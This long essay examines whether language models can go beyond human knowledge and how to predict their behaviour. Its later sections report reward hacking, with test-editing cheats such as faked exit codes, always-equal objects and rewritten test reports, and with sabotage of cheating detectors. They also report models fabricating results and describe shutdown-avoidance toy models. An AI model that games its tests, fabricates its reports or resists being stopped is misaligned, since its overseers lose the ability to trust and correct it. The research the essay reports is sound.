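If language models learned most of their skills from people, it is hard to see how they could discover much that no person knows. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, Byrnes describes two possible outcomes. In the first, language models keep getting their abilities mainly from imitation. He thinks they would then never work out things far beyond what people have written, so they would fall short of superintelligence and some other kind of AI would reach it. In the second, someone finds a way to take language models far past human data. Byrnes thinks this can only work by making them choose actions for their results, which would turn them into consequentialist AIs. He expects the first outcome but says it hardly matters, since he expects a consequentialist superintelligence to be ruthless by default either way.

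Byrnes argues that we have the same brains as our ancestors in Pleistocene Africa, who had no textbooks to learn from, yet people have since invented science, industry and a $100 trillion global economy. The optimist in his dialogue objects that even the best experts go only one small step past what others have done, and that language models can do that too. Byrnes replies that people's steps add up over the centuries, which he credits to the planning and reward learning in their brains.

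The dilemma therefore depends on the claims that imitators can't become much better than the people they imitate and that goal-directed learners can. Researchers have tested both claims in board games, where it is easy to tell which player is better.

### Beating the teachers

DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go by playing against itself, starting with random moves. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (Silver et al., 2017) compared it with a network of the same design trained to predict the moves in human games. The human-trained network was better at predicting professional players' moves, at 54.3 percent against 49.0 percent, but the self-taught program was beating it within a day. After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games out of 100 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

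A learner that aims to win can therefore go beyond human play and become worse at predicting what people would do. But Go has exact rules and a clear result at the end of every game, while a scientist with a new theory seldom has either.

An imitator can also outperform the people it imitates. In *Transcendence* (2024), Edwin Zhang and colleagues trained a network to predict moves in online chess games between players rated no higher than 1000. The network reached a rating of about 1500, although nobody had rewarded it for winning.

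The improvement came from sharpening the network's probabilities, as Karan and Du did with complete answers. A setting called the temperature, *T*, controls how much the program sharpens the probability *p* of each move:

new probability ∝ *p*^(1/*T*)

At *T* = 1 the program copies the players' probabilities exactly, and at lower temperatures it favours the likelier moves more strongly. Suppose a typical player finds the best move in a position 40 percent of the time and makes each of six mistakes 10 percent of the time. At *T* = 0.5 the program squares these probabilities, which gives the best move a weight of 0.16 and the six mistakes a combined weight of 0.06. It therefore plays the best move 73 percent of the time, and this rises towards 100 percent as *T* approaches zero. In effect the players vote on each move, and the best move gets the most votes because their mistakes are spread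 over different moves.

Voting works badly when most players make the same mistake. If 60 percent of them grab a pawn that is a trap, a low temperature makes the imitator grab it every time, so it does worse than a typical player. Voting also can't produce a good move that none of the players would consider. Zhang and colleagues found no such gain when they trained on players rated up to 1500, and they suggested that those players' choices weren't varied enough.

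The same effect could make a language model more reliable than most of the experts it learned from, since experts often make different mistakes. But it couldn't correct a mistake they all made. For example, averaging the opinions of physicists in 1900 would only have strengthened the consensus that time passes at the same rate for everyone.

### The sealed box

Byrnes proposed a much harder test in his replies to readers. Millions of language models would run in a sealed virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years, with no human input, and we would then check whether they had developed new sciences. He thinks people in such a world would have created whole new fields, and that language models as we know them could not.

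Byrnes reaches this conclusion by asking where the models would store their discoveries. One option is the context window, the text a model can take into account at once, which would have to hold textbooks for every new field. He doubts this would work, because models handle large amounts of interrelated material poorly when it is unlike anything in their training data. He thinks it more likely that the models' weights, the numbers that training adjusts, would need updating. But then something must also select which ideas are worth learning. If the models learned whatever they rated as correct, he expects their errors to compound.

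An outside check would make a long chain of results much more likely to be free of mistakes. Suppose each new result depends on the one before, and the models judge each result correctly 99 percent of the time. The chance that a chain of 500 results contains no mistakes is less than 1 percent. If an outside check catches 99 out of every 100 mistakes, that chance rises to 95 percent.

Byrnes thinks the mechanism that selects ideas and strategies must be consequentialist to keep working inside the box. Over the centuries, the models would learn more and more from this mechanism, until hardly any of their behaviour came from human text.

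That conclusion is less certain than the need for a check. A proof checker can reject a false proof, and an experiment can refute a theory, though neither has goals for the world. But most of the countless true statements are useless, so something also has to choose which questions to pursue. It is harder to see how it could do that for centuries without some preference about where the research should lead.

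One reader objected that a perfect imitator of humans would pass the test, because humans invented writing and everything that followed. The reader said that if language models fail, it is because they imitate people badly, which is not an argument against imitation itself. Byrnes answered that he was claiming only that nothing in language models corresponds to the way people keep learning over long periods. The reader then asked whether an AI could imitate that process too, along with the social instincts that guide it in people. If it could, the box might then contain inventors who were goal-directed but no more ruthless than humans are.

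### Learning to learn by watching

Continual learning means gaining lasting new knowledge and skills during use, beyond what fits in the current conversation. Byrnes argued in 2026 that an AI can't learn to do this by imitating a system that does it.

Byrnes's example is a deep Q network, a program that learns Atari games from the score. Suppose a second network is trained to predict each move the first one makes while learning Breakout, starting from its first random moves. Engineers then freeze the imitator's weights and let it play. Byrnes thinks it could play well, since its training included good play. He doesn't think it would keep improving over the next ten million moves and discover strategies that weren't in its training data, as the deep Q network would.

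An ideal imitator with unlimited computing power could imitate a deep Q network as it learns. It would consider every possible program, identify the one it had observed as a deep Q network, and run one. A real imitator has a fixed network, so its temporary internal activity would have to reproduce the effect of millions of weight changes, each building on earlier ones. Byrnes thinks the only practical way to find out where millions of steps of learning lead is to carry them out, which means running the learning algorithm rather than imitating it.

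Byrnes applies the same reasoning to people. A language model can imitate Joe as he is today, or as he would be after a month of studying a branch of mathematics that the model already knows. But Byrnes doesn't think it can imitate the learning itself well enough to keep matching Joe as he moves into a subject that nobody has invented yet.

Several readers replied that a language model can write notes to itself. Today's models are transformers, networks that pass their input through a fixed number of layers to produce each token. A network with 100 layers can take only 100 steps in a row before it must output something. But it can then read its own output and continue, so by the time it has written 10,000 tokens it has taken a million steps. Written tokens carry little information, however. Choosing one token out of 100,000 conveys about 17 bits, so 10,000 tokens convey at most about 21 kilobytes,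 whereas a large model's weights take up many gigabytes. (The network can also reuse some of its internal activity from earlier tokens, but each layer can draw only on what lower layers produced.)

Byrnes doubts that any notes would be good enough. He imagines training a model on text with all trace of linear algebra removed, then giving it a linear algebra textbook. The subject has many ideas, such as matrices, rank and eigenvectors, that make sense only in terms of one another. A student could spend weeks on the book, and sentences that were gibberish at first would become clear because the student's brain had changed. The model's weights would stay the same, so Byrnes expects the book and the model's own notes on it to remain gibberish to the model.

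Byrnes says much the same about people who forget everything after an hour. A reader had wondered whether clever adults with this condition could still invent things by taking obsessive notes. Byrnes thinks a relay of them would never invent linear algebra, because it takes more than an hour to get used to each other's ideas.

Nobody has run the linear algebra experiment. One reader argued that reinforcement learning could teach a model to write explanations suited to how it reads, so that it would grasp each new idea quickly enough to use it in developing the next. This might be very inefficient, but the reader pointed out that people also took a long time to develop linear algebra.

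Other readers pointed to in-context reinforcement learning, in which a network with frozen weights appears to learn by trial and error. In 2022 Michael Laskin and colleagues at DeepMind trained a transformer on records of other AIs learning simple tasks, such as finding an unmarked square in a dark room. When the square was somewhere new, the transformer improved from one attempt to the next.

Byrnes thinks such networks have learned about the tasks rather than how to learn. Similarly, someone who watches a friend take 20 tries to beat a video game boss, then beats it in two, has learned how to beat that boss. He suggested that a fairer test would be to stop recording the teacher before it has finished improving and see whether the student goes on to do better than anything it saw. One reader thought a later study had shown this, but withdrew the claim after looking at its graph again.

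A second reader got a tiny network to imitate a standard method of choosing among slot machines over 50 turns, and it continued to learn successfully up to turn 100. The network had a kind of running memory that standard transformers lack, and the method it copied needs only a few running totals. This is very far from inventing a science, but it shows that a network can imitate some learning. Byrnes accepts that a network with a large enough running memory could in principle imitate much more, but he doesn't believe that training would ever find such a network.

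Another reply is that learning from consequences can happen across a series of models instead of within one. Each new version of ChatGPT has in a sense learned from what happened to earlier versions, because developers study failures and complaints and train the next version accordingly. But people decide which lessons to draw, and there would be no people in the sealed box.

One reader had long argued, like Byrnes, that notes and context would not be enough, but admitted that this view had made their predictions worse. The reader now leaned towards thinking that a model could learn continually if developers occasionally trained it on its own reasoning. Byrnes would count that as real continual learning because it changes the weights. He doubts that a closed group of language models could use it to invent and absorb useful concepts, but when a reader cited a new mathematics system as evidence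 that they could, he replied that time would tell.

### Learning on the job in late 2026

People at Anthropic were more optimistic. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said continual learning might not be as difficult as it seems, and the researcher Sholto Douglas predicted that it would be solved satisfactorily in 2026.

Whether it did depends on what counts as learning. Many products keep notes, such as a chatbot that stores a user's name or a coding assistant that rereads instructions it wrote last week. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* distinguishes this from learning that changes the weights. Developers can delete a harmful note, but they don't know how to reliably remove a harmful behaviour that a network has learned. Harrington, Saxena and colleagues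 (2026), in *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning*, observe that the field largely treats continual learning as a problem of managing context.

Some systems do change their weights. Cursor, a programming-tools company, has used reinforcement learning on its users' sessions to update its Composer model as often as every five hours. Sakana AI, a Japanese company, introduced Doc-to-LoRA in February 2026. In this method, one network reads a document and immediately produces a small set of changes to another network's weights, so the second network can use the document without having it in context.

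The changes are small because they follow a restricted pattern. A 4,000-by-4,000 grid of weights holds 16 million numbers. Engineers can write a change to it as the product of two thin grids, 4,000 by 8 and 8 by 4,000, which together hold only 64,000 numbers. The change then takes less compute to produce and less memory to store, but the model can learn only a limited amount from one update. Byrnes doesn't think this method is the kind of learning he has in mind, which can build one new field on top of another.

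*What are the real problems of continual learning?*, an essay on the history of the problem, is more hopeful about forgetting than about cumulative learning, in which each thing learned makes the next one easier. Early neural networks tended to forget old tasks when they were trained on new ones. Large pretrained models forget much less, but they are weaker at cumulative learning. A mathematician who knows hundreds of concepts will learn another one faster. A language model can often pick up a new task within a conversation, but nobody has a general method for carrying that knowledge further.

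The essay adds that a model might not need continual learning to reach new insights. A mathematician may learn a new field more efficiently than a language model, but the model could still find something new in it.

### Hundreds of new theorems

In 2026 language models began to produce a lot of apparently new mathematics. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presents results that an internal version of GPT-6 Astra produced on ten open problems, in fields from group theory to lattice cryptography. OpenAI estimated that finding the solutions cost about $2,000 in total, based on the prices of one of its existing models. People then wrote the papers with the model's help, and the model translated each argument into Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) notes that Anthropic and Google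 had also reported advances.

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published far more: 722 manuscripts from a model it hadn't released, covering 372 groups of results. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer report in *On mass-produced math* (2026) that OpenAI claimed to have fully solved 63 percent of the 372 problems and to have solved special cases of another 27 percent. One manuscript claims to prove a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. In The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’* (2026), the mathematician Alex Kontorovich says a human who had done this would get "an instant Fields Medal".

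The model had attempted about 4,000 problems. Dividing 372 by 4,000 gives about 9 percent, which isn't a reliable success rate because some of the 372 results are partial. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* also reports that OpenAI published only the results it considered significant. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, wants the company to publish the failures too.

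About 156 of the main results, or 42 percent, have Lean certificates. A certificate shows that a proof establishes the statement written in Lean, but a person still has to check that this is the statement mathematicians care about. Four days after the release, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed this for the new results. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts on 7 October because of a wrong sign in one of them, and revised 14 others. Sutherland expects most of the results to be right or fixable, but also expects some of the proofs without certificates to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

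An earlier result shows why the certificates need checking. In September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for flowing liquids and gases. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge compared the paper with its Lean code and found the two contained different arguments. Hansen thinks the code describes a valid solution. OpenAI said its models might have found two separate proofs.

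OpenAI announced three more results on 26 October. One contradicts the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely held belief about how long computers must take to solve certain hard problems. Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics* says that the scientists who proposed the hypothesis joined a group examining the proof. Another result concerns Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe the forces between particles. OpenAI has kept that 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists studies it, so outsiders can't yet judge it.

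### Are there new ideas in them?

A correct proof can solve an old problem without containing a new idea. After the Navier–Stokes announcement, some sceptics argued online that AI mathematics so far consisted of counterexamples and other laborious constructions from familiar parts. Byrnes was inclined to agree, and suggested a rough test based on how hard a result is for other mathematicians to understand. He thought that great work by the best mathematicians takes others days or weeks of struggle to absorb, because they have to build new concepts, but that mathematicians with the right background could usually understand an AI's result straight away if someone explained it properly.

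The October manuscripts don't fit the sceptics' description very well. Only 78 of the 372 results are counterexamples, according to Leech and colleagues, and most of the rest are general proofs. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, says all 372 papers contain "clever new ideas" and expects mathematicians to find many uses for these ideas once they understand them. He works on the theory of computation, which several of the results concern, but he can hardly have checked every paper within days.

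Byrnes's test is difficult to apply to them. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that a colleague of the Australian mathematician Melissa Lee couldn't understand a manuscript about a favourite problem. That might be because it contains unfamiliar concepts or because the model's explanation was poor. Roland Bauerschmidt, of New York University, called some of the texts AI slop. The texts will be easier to judge once mathematicians have tried their methods on other problems. If a method keeps proving useful, it will be hard to dismiss as a lucky combination of old tricks.

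If most of the results hold up, they are strong evidence against the claim that language models can only repeat what people have written. Byrnes doesn't make that claim, and accepts that models can combine familiar ideas in new ways. A model trained on nearly all of mathematics can combine ideas from more fields than any one person knows. How far such combinations can go is an open question, but by late 2026 they had gone much further than "one small step" suggests.

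The results don't settle Byrnes's dilemma, because OpenAI hasn't said how much of the model's skill came from imitation. If most of it came from RLVR, the model had already started to get its abilities in the second way he describes. The manuscripts also build on centuries of human mathematics. Researchers could get closer to the sealed box if they stopped giving a model new human work, trained it repeatedly on its own verified results, and checked whether it developed new theories that later rounds depended on.

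### The case for keeping AI a tool

Byrnes's dilemma is about how a single AI could go far beyond human knowledge. Some researchers think a collection of tools could do this even if none of them had its own goals.

Engineers have good reasons to share Richards's doubts about a single system for every job. AlphaFold's developers can choose data and a design that suit proteins, and they can test the system on its one job. But AlphaFold can't invent tools we don't have, whereas the able new colleague Byrnes describes could.

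Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, responded to this in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He pointed out that AI development itself consists of tasks, such as collecting data, proposing designs, training networks and testing them. Developers can automate these one at a time. The result would be a set of services, including one for making new services. If a customer needed to predict protein shapes, one system might propose several designs, a second might train them and a third look for faults, and people would choose which to use. Together the services could do anything Byrnes's colleague could do, but each would have a limited task, budget and deadline.

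On this model, AI learns mostly during development. Developers could improve a translation service every month by releasing a better version, and the version in use wouldn't need aims that lasted beyond the current document. Drexler could also say that the sealed box tests an ability nobody needs. If people remain available to set the questions and judge the answers, AI doesn't need to manage without them for a thousand years.

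Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of modern neural networks, proposed a tool for science in particular. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which he wrote with a group of colleagues, describes a "Scientist AI" with two parts. One part produces theories that might explain the data, and the other uses them to answer questions. The system never settles on a single theory. It weights each by how probable the evidence makes it:

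P(answer) = sum over theories of P(answer | theory) × P(theory | evidence)

Suppose researchers ask a Scientist AI how likely a new drug is to cause liver damage, and it has two theories. The first is 90 percent likely to be true and gives a 1 percent chance of damage, while the second is 10 percent likely and gives a 60 percent chance. The AI's estimate would be 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.6, or about 7 percent. An AI that accepted only the likelier theory would estimate 1 percent. The Scientist AI could also identify the experiment that would best distinguish the two theories. The researchers would run the experiment and give the AI the result, and it would adjust the probability of each theory.

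This proposal is the strongest challenge to the claim that discovery needs a goal-directed learner. The system would choose theories by how well they explained the evidence and experiments by how much they would reveal, so it wouldn't need to prefer one state of the world to another. Bengio and his co-authors also want to use it as a guard that estimates how likely an agent's next action is to cause harm and blocks the action if the risk is too high. It would be difficult to build because nobody can list every plausible theory. A neural network would have to approximate the sum over them, and its approximation might be worst in unfamiliar cases.

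### Tools in a loop

Byrnes doubts that tools would be powerful enough. He thinks agents will have creative ideas that tools can't, and that even a safe and useful tool would only delay the problem until another group built an agent. Gwern Branwen had argued this more fully in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016). He argued that a company that lets its AI trade directly will beat one whose AI only recommends trades and must wait for someone to approve them. He also argued that an AI learns and thinks better if it can choose which data to collect and which calculations to run, and that making such choices well is already a kind of agency.

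A short program can also turn a tool into an agent by repeatedly querying it for the action that would best achieve a goal, carrying out that action and feeding back the result.

Developers have done much the same with language models. Early chatbots only returned text, which the user then had to act on. By 2026 a programmer could describe a change in a sentence or two and have a coding agent find the right files, edit them, run the tests and fix what failed. Customers wanted finished work more than advice, as one would expect from Branwen's economic argument.

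The agents are less like Byrnes's colleague than that might suggest. They usually work on a task someone gives them, stop when they finish and keep little more than notes for next time. OpenAI said its model spent about 88 hours on the Navier–Stokes problem, followed by 17 hours of formalising and checking the proof. Even a job that long resembles Drexler's services, which have a definite task and an end.

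The evidence on whether tools are less capable is mixed. The October results took, on average, about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Leech and colleagues think this rules out swarms of 10,000 agents like those OpenAI had used before. A fairly modest system that takes a question and returns a proof can apparently do a great deal of mathematics, though it may still search for the proof in a goal-directed way, by trying a step, seeing where it leads and going back. Byrnes is happy for ruthless AIs to play chess or design chips, so he needn't object to one whose only goal is to find proofs.

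Discovery could therefore require goal-directed search without requiring an AI that has aims outside its subject. This is most plausible in mathematics, where the whole search can take place on a computer. A biologist has to order materials, share equipment and persuade someone to fund the work. An AI doing biology would need to plan actions like these in the real world, unless people kept those tasks for themselves, as Bengio proposes.

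In mathematics, people may already be giving up one of those parts. Infobae reports that several mathematicians suspected the model, rather than anyone at OpenAI, had come up with some of the questions in the October release, because the questions were so specialised or went against what experts believed. OpenAI didn't answer when *Scientific American* asked about this. If the mathematicians are right, the model was deciding what was worth discovering, a decision Drexler and Bengio would leave to people.

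## What each picture predicts, and how the predictions have fared

Mathematicians can check an AI's proof once it is finished, but someone who leaves an AI to run a project for a week has to predict how it will behave. Each picture of AI leads to a different way of making that prediction. If the AI is an imitator, we can ask what the kind of person it imitates would do in its place. If it is an artificial brain, we can ask what it learned to want from its past rewards and which actions would serve that. If it is a tool, we can ask what its specification covers and which situations its makers tested.

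### Three ways to predict a machine

The philosopher Daniel Dennett described three "stances" that people take when they predict what something will do. From the physical stance, we apply the laws of physics to its materials to predict, for example, that a clock will stop if its battery leaks. From the design stance, we ignore the materials and assume the clock will do what its designer intended, so we expect an alarm set for seven to ring at seven. From the intentional stance, we treat the thing as having beliefs and desires and expect it to act rationally on them. Dennett's example was a chess computer, which we can expect to save its queen without knowing anything about its circuits or program.

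The higher stances take much less work but rely on riskier assumptions. The design stance fails if the clock is broken, and the intentional stance fails if the system doesn't act sensibly on anything we could call a desire. In either case, we have to go back to a lower stance.

Predicting a language model's output from the physical stance amounts to running the model. A network with 100 billion weights needs roughly 200 billion additions and multiplications to produce a token, and carrying them all out would show what the network does with one prompt but not what it does with prompts nobody has tried. Interpretability researchers hope to do better by finding patterns in those calculations that hold across many prompts.

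The design stance suits a tool, and the intentional stance suits an artificial brain, although its desires may be unfamiliar. To predict an imitator, we take the intentional stance towards the person it imitates and assume that the network will do what that person would do. We also have to drop Dennett's assumption of rationality, since people get tired, show off and forget things. The chess program Maia, for example, is easier to predict if we expect blunders. To predict how an imitator will respond to a jailbreak made of gibberish, we have to go back to the design or physical stance.

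Dennett thought that if we can reliably predict what a system does by treating it as having beliefs and desires (the "intentional stance"), then it has them in the only sense that matters. Many philosophers disagree, but a forecaster can test which stance leads to accurate predictions without settling that dispute.

### Knowing who will win

When a system is cleverer than the person predicting it, the intentional stance can help predict what the system will achieve, but not every step it will take. Yudkowsky pointed out in 2008 that he could be almost sure Garry Kasparov would beat an ordinary player at chess without knowing which moves Kasparov would make. If he could predict every move, he could play as well as Kasparov by making those moves himself.

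Chess ratings put numbers on this. If one player's rating is *D* points higher than the other's, the stronger player's expected score per game, counting a draw as half a point, is

1 / (1 + 10^(−*D*/400))

With a gap of 800 Elo points, the stronger player's expected score is 0.99. Suppose a spectator can guess each of that player's moves half the time. Over a game of 40 moves, the chance of guessing them all is 0.5^40, or about one in a trillion. So the spectator can be very confident about the result with almost no chance of predicting all of the stronger player's moves.

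Some of the means a planner will use are predictable too. A strong chess player will usually hold on to the queen, because a queen helps with almost any plan. Money, computing power, information and not being switched off would help an AI with nearly any large aim, so AI researchers expect capable planners with very different goals to seek the same things, which they call instrumental convergence. Liron Shapira, host of the podcast *Doom Debates*, interviewed Byrnes in early 2026 and illustrated the idea with a toy model by the investor Jaan Tallinn. In the model, a robot on a grid has to push boxes to a finish line while a human holds a remote control with a stop button. The robot only searches for the sequence of moves with the highest score, and running over the human leads to a higher score because then nobody can stop it.

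These predictions depend on knowing the goal. A player of suicide chess will try to lose the queen, and a spectator who doesn't know which game is being played will confidently predict the wrong result. The prediction that an AI will acquire and keep resources also describes only a tendency. In ordinary chess, good players sacrifice their queens when it wins the game, and an AI with an hour to fix a small program would gain nothing by acquiring a data centre.

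### The failing tests

Programmers write automatic tests that run a program and compare its results with the correct ones. Suppose someone gives an AI a program with 200 tests, 12 of which fail, and tells it to make them all pass. It fixes the faults behind 11 of the failures. The last fault is very hard to fix, but the AI notices that it can also edit the test files. It could delete the test that still fails, or change its expected result.

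If the AI is an imitator, it should do what a competent professional would do. Most would keep trying for a while and then report that one test still fails. Some programmers quietly disable a test at the end of a long day, so we should expect the AI to edit a few tests, and to edit more if something in the conversation suggests a careless programmer. If the AI edited tests far more often than the people it is supposed to resemble, or in ways no programmer would think of, that would count against this method.

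If a general AI is an artificial brain, predicting its behaviour requires knowing how it earned its rewards. Suppose its trainers rewarded it whenever all the tests passed, however it got them to pass. It has probably come to like seeing test suites pass, and editing the test file is the easiest way to make that happen. We can predict that the suite will pass without knowing which trick the AI will use. If the AI repeatedly declined to make an easy, undetectable edit, after training that had always rewarded such edits, that would count against this method of prediction.

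If the AI is a tool, the instruction "make them all pass" covers both repairing the code and editing the tests, so we would have to look at whether its makers tried it on tasks with editable tests. If they did, and it left the tests alone, we expect it to do so again. If they didn't, we can't make a prediction this way. Finding a new way round an obstacle its makers never considered would count against the view that the AI is a tool. If the programmer locks the test files and the AI alters the program that runs them, it is hard to still think of it as a device that does what its makers prepared it for.

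One edit wouldn't distinguish the three pictures, since all of them allow for it. Changing the conditions would be more informative:

| Change | Imitator of a conscientious programmer | Artificial brain rewarded for passing suites | Tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| A note says nobody will review the work | Few edits, as before | More edits | No change, unless its makers trained it on such notes |
| The instructions forbid editing the tests | Edits nearly stop | Edits continue where nobody would notice | Edits stop if its makers tested this rule |
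| The AI learns that a locked copy of the tests will decide its score | No change | It leaves the editable copy alone and looks for a way to reach the other | No change |

Researchers have run experiments much like this. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI September 2026* (2026), a survey by Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, cites several. (Reward hacking is another name for specification gaming.) The survey also quotes a model's private reasoning about a checking function: "We can circumvent verify to always return true." In ImpossibleBench, one of the studies it cites, Ziqian Zhong, Aditi Raghunathan and Nicholas Carlini altered the tests for programming tasks to contradict the written instructions. An honest solution can't pass such a test, so every pass involves cheating. OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76 percent of the time on one set of these tasks.

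Asking what a professional would do gave a bad prediction here, because no reputable programmer cheats on three tasks out of four. But clearer instructions to stop and report a faulty test nearly eliminated GPT-5's cheating on short problems, as one would expect of an assistant that tries to follow instructions but has misunderstood them. The same instructions helped much less on larger tasks. Impossible tasks are also an extreme case, so the results don't show how common cheating is in ordinary work.

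### Buying skill with niceness

Byrnes predicted in *Foom & Doom 2* that RLVR would increase the ratio of treacherous to sincere kindness. He argued that training on human approval leaves this ratio as pretraining set it, but RLVR rewards success at a task by any means the checking program accepts.

Byrnes suggests thinking of this as an exchange rate, the amount of niceness a model loses for each gain in skill. Suppose one in ten of a model's kind replies is treacherous and the rest are sincere, and each round of training multiplies the ratio of treacherous to sincere replies by 1.5. After ten rounds, there are more than six treacherous replies for every sincere one. If developers can get the factor down to 1.05, about 15 percent of the kind replies are treacherous after ten rounds. Much therefore depends on how good the training is, and Byrnes accepts that developers can improve it. Early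 training tasks contained mistakes that let models succeed by lying and cheating, and he assumes that developers will correct them.

He doesn't know whether treachery can ever be prevented without losing some performance. Whatever an AI is trying to do, it could probably do it better by secretly sending out a copy of itself to gather resources, provided it could get away with that. So once the model was clever enough, training that rewarded only success would always favour treachery.

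Byrnes based the forecast partly on reports from heavy users that the reasoning models of early 2025 lied and cheated more than their predecessors, so those reports can't also confirm it. A fair test has to use later models or experiments that change the training.

### When cheating changes the character

An experiment by Betley and colleagues shows that a narrow bad habit learned by imitation can spread to the rest of a model's behaviour. They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security holes that the user wasn't told about. On a selected set of open questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, the trained model gave malicious answers about 20 percent of the time, and the original model never did. The experiment is often taken as a warning about reward, but the model was trained on examples of what to write, so the result doesn't show that reinforcement learning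 produces such habits.

MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, supplied that missing step in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). They told a pretrained model about ways to cheat, either in the prompt or by training it on invented documents. Then they gave it real coding tasks from Anthropic's own reinforcement learning and rewarded it for passing the tests.

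The cheats were simple. The model could end the program before the tests ran, using the exit code that signals success. It could return an object that counted as equal to anything, so that every comparison with the right answer succeeded. Or it could rewrite the test report to show each failure as a pass.

The model learned to cheat, and at about the same time it began to misbehave in situations unrelated to passing tests. It cooperated with malicious users. When the researchers asked it a simple question about its goals, about half of its replies included private reasoning about hiding harmful aims behind a friendly answer. They also had it work on the code for a project like their own, meant to detect cheating, and it tried to sabotage the work in 12 percent of attempts.

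This is good evidence that rewarding success can destroy a model's inherited decency, as Byrnes feared, though it doesn't seem to have happened in the way he described. In another version of the experiment, the researchers added a line to the training prompt saying that cheating was acceptable for this task. The model still cheated almost all the time, and for the same rewards, but its misbehaviour elsewhere fell by 75 to 90 percent. If we looked only at which actions had earned reward, we would expect the two models to turn out alike. The difference fits the persona selection model, since cheating with permission isn't evidence of a bad character. So even after heavy reinforcement learning, treating the model as an imitator gave the better prediction.

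MacDiarmid and colleagues chose tasks on which cheating was possible and made sure the model knew how to cheat, so their results don't show how often ordinary training has this effect. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes a follow-up that used the same three cheats on coding problems outside Anthropic's training, leaving out problems that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could solve at the first try. The follow-up reproduced only part of the effect.

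The original study also showed that how a model behaves in conversation can be a poor guide to how it behaves elsewhere. Anthropic's usual safety training, with prompts that looked like ordinary chat, made the model behave well in conversations, but it still misbehaved when working on longer tasks as an agent.

### Cheating in the models of 2026

Experiments with deliberately flawed training don't establish what happens to the models that companies sell. OpenAI acknowledges in its system card for GPT-5.6, the report on the model's safety testing, that the model goes beyond what users intended more often than GPT-5.5 did, including by taking actions they hadn't asked for, though it says the absolute rates remain low.

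Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* gives the figure behind that statement. In about 1 in 400 cases (0.251 percent) on real coding tasks from OpenAI's employees, GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest version, did something a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as uploading sensitive data to an unapproved service or making up research results. OpenAI partly blames "overeagerness to complete the task".

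A rate of 1 in 400 is low enough for many people never to see the behaviour. Someone who gives the model 300 tasks has a 47 percent chance of never seeing it, while a company that gives the model 10,000 tasks a day should expect about 25 cases in that time.

The model behaved much worse in a different setting. METR (2026), an organisation that measures how long a task AI can complete, tried to test GPT-5.6 Sol on its usual set of software tasks, and found that the result depended heavily on how it detected and treated cheating. The Decoder reports that the model cheated on these tests more than any before it. Its time horizon, the length of task it can complete half the time, came out at about 11 hours on one way of counting the cheating and 270 hours on another. (METR evaluated the model under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI reviewed and approved its post.)

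These results point in the direction Byrnes forecast. They support him less than they appear to, because OpenAI hasn't published how much reinforcement learning either model had, and GPT-5.6 differs from GPT-5.5 in other ways. In February 2026 Byrnes told Shapira that the companies had more or less worked out how to limit the damage from RLVR since early models such as OpenAI's o3. Four months later METR couldn't give the newest model it tested a reliable score, so Byrnes seems to have given the companies too much credit, or to have assumed too quickly that faults in the training tasks would disappear.

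The results also concern cheating, whereas the forecast was about treachery. An overeager employee who invents a result to finish on time is dishonest, but that is different from being kind for years while waiting for a chance to take over. The published figures for GPT-5.6 don't show whether treachery has become more likely.

### A habit or an aim

The gap between 1 task in 400 and a test that METR could hardly score suggests that the setting matters a lot. nostalgebraist, a pseudonymous writer on language models, argued in 2026 that RLVR doesn't have a uniform effect on behaviour. Nostalgebraist had expected it to produce a model that always works out how it will be graded and does whatever gets the best grade, which would be unpleasant but easy to predict. Instead, many recent models seem to have picked up shallow reflexes that appear in situations resembling training and don't fit the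 character the models otherwise present.

Coding assistants, for example, often copy the same lines into several places, although any experienced programmer would put them in one shared function. When asked, they explain very well why copying is bad practice. Nostalgebraist suspects the training tasks end too soon for a model's untidy code to cause it problems. Similarly, given 15 data points, Claude may divide them into three improvised groups and report a promising trend. When challenged, it chooses the right statistical test, runs it correctly and reports a p-value of 0.47, meaning chance alone would produce a trend at least that strong nearly half the time.

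It is hard to name a person who does both of these things, so asking what a careful analyst would do is a poor way to predict this behaviour. A system pursuing the user's approval would surely stop once it learned that this user disliked such claims, but Nostalgebraist finds that the habits persist.

The argument rests mostly on one person's experience with these models, and on comparisons that are hard to interpret. For instance, nostalgebraist noticed quirks of style in DeepSeek-R1 but not in DeepSeek-V3. The main difference is that only R1 was trained with RLVR, though the two models' training was also linked in other ways. A final stage of R1's training, in which other language models judged its answers, lasted only 400 steps because the developers saw R1 starting to exploit the judges.

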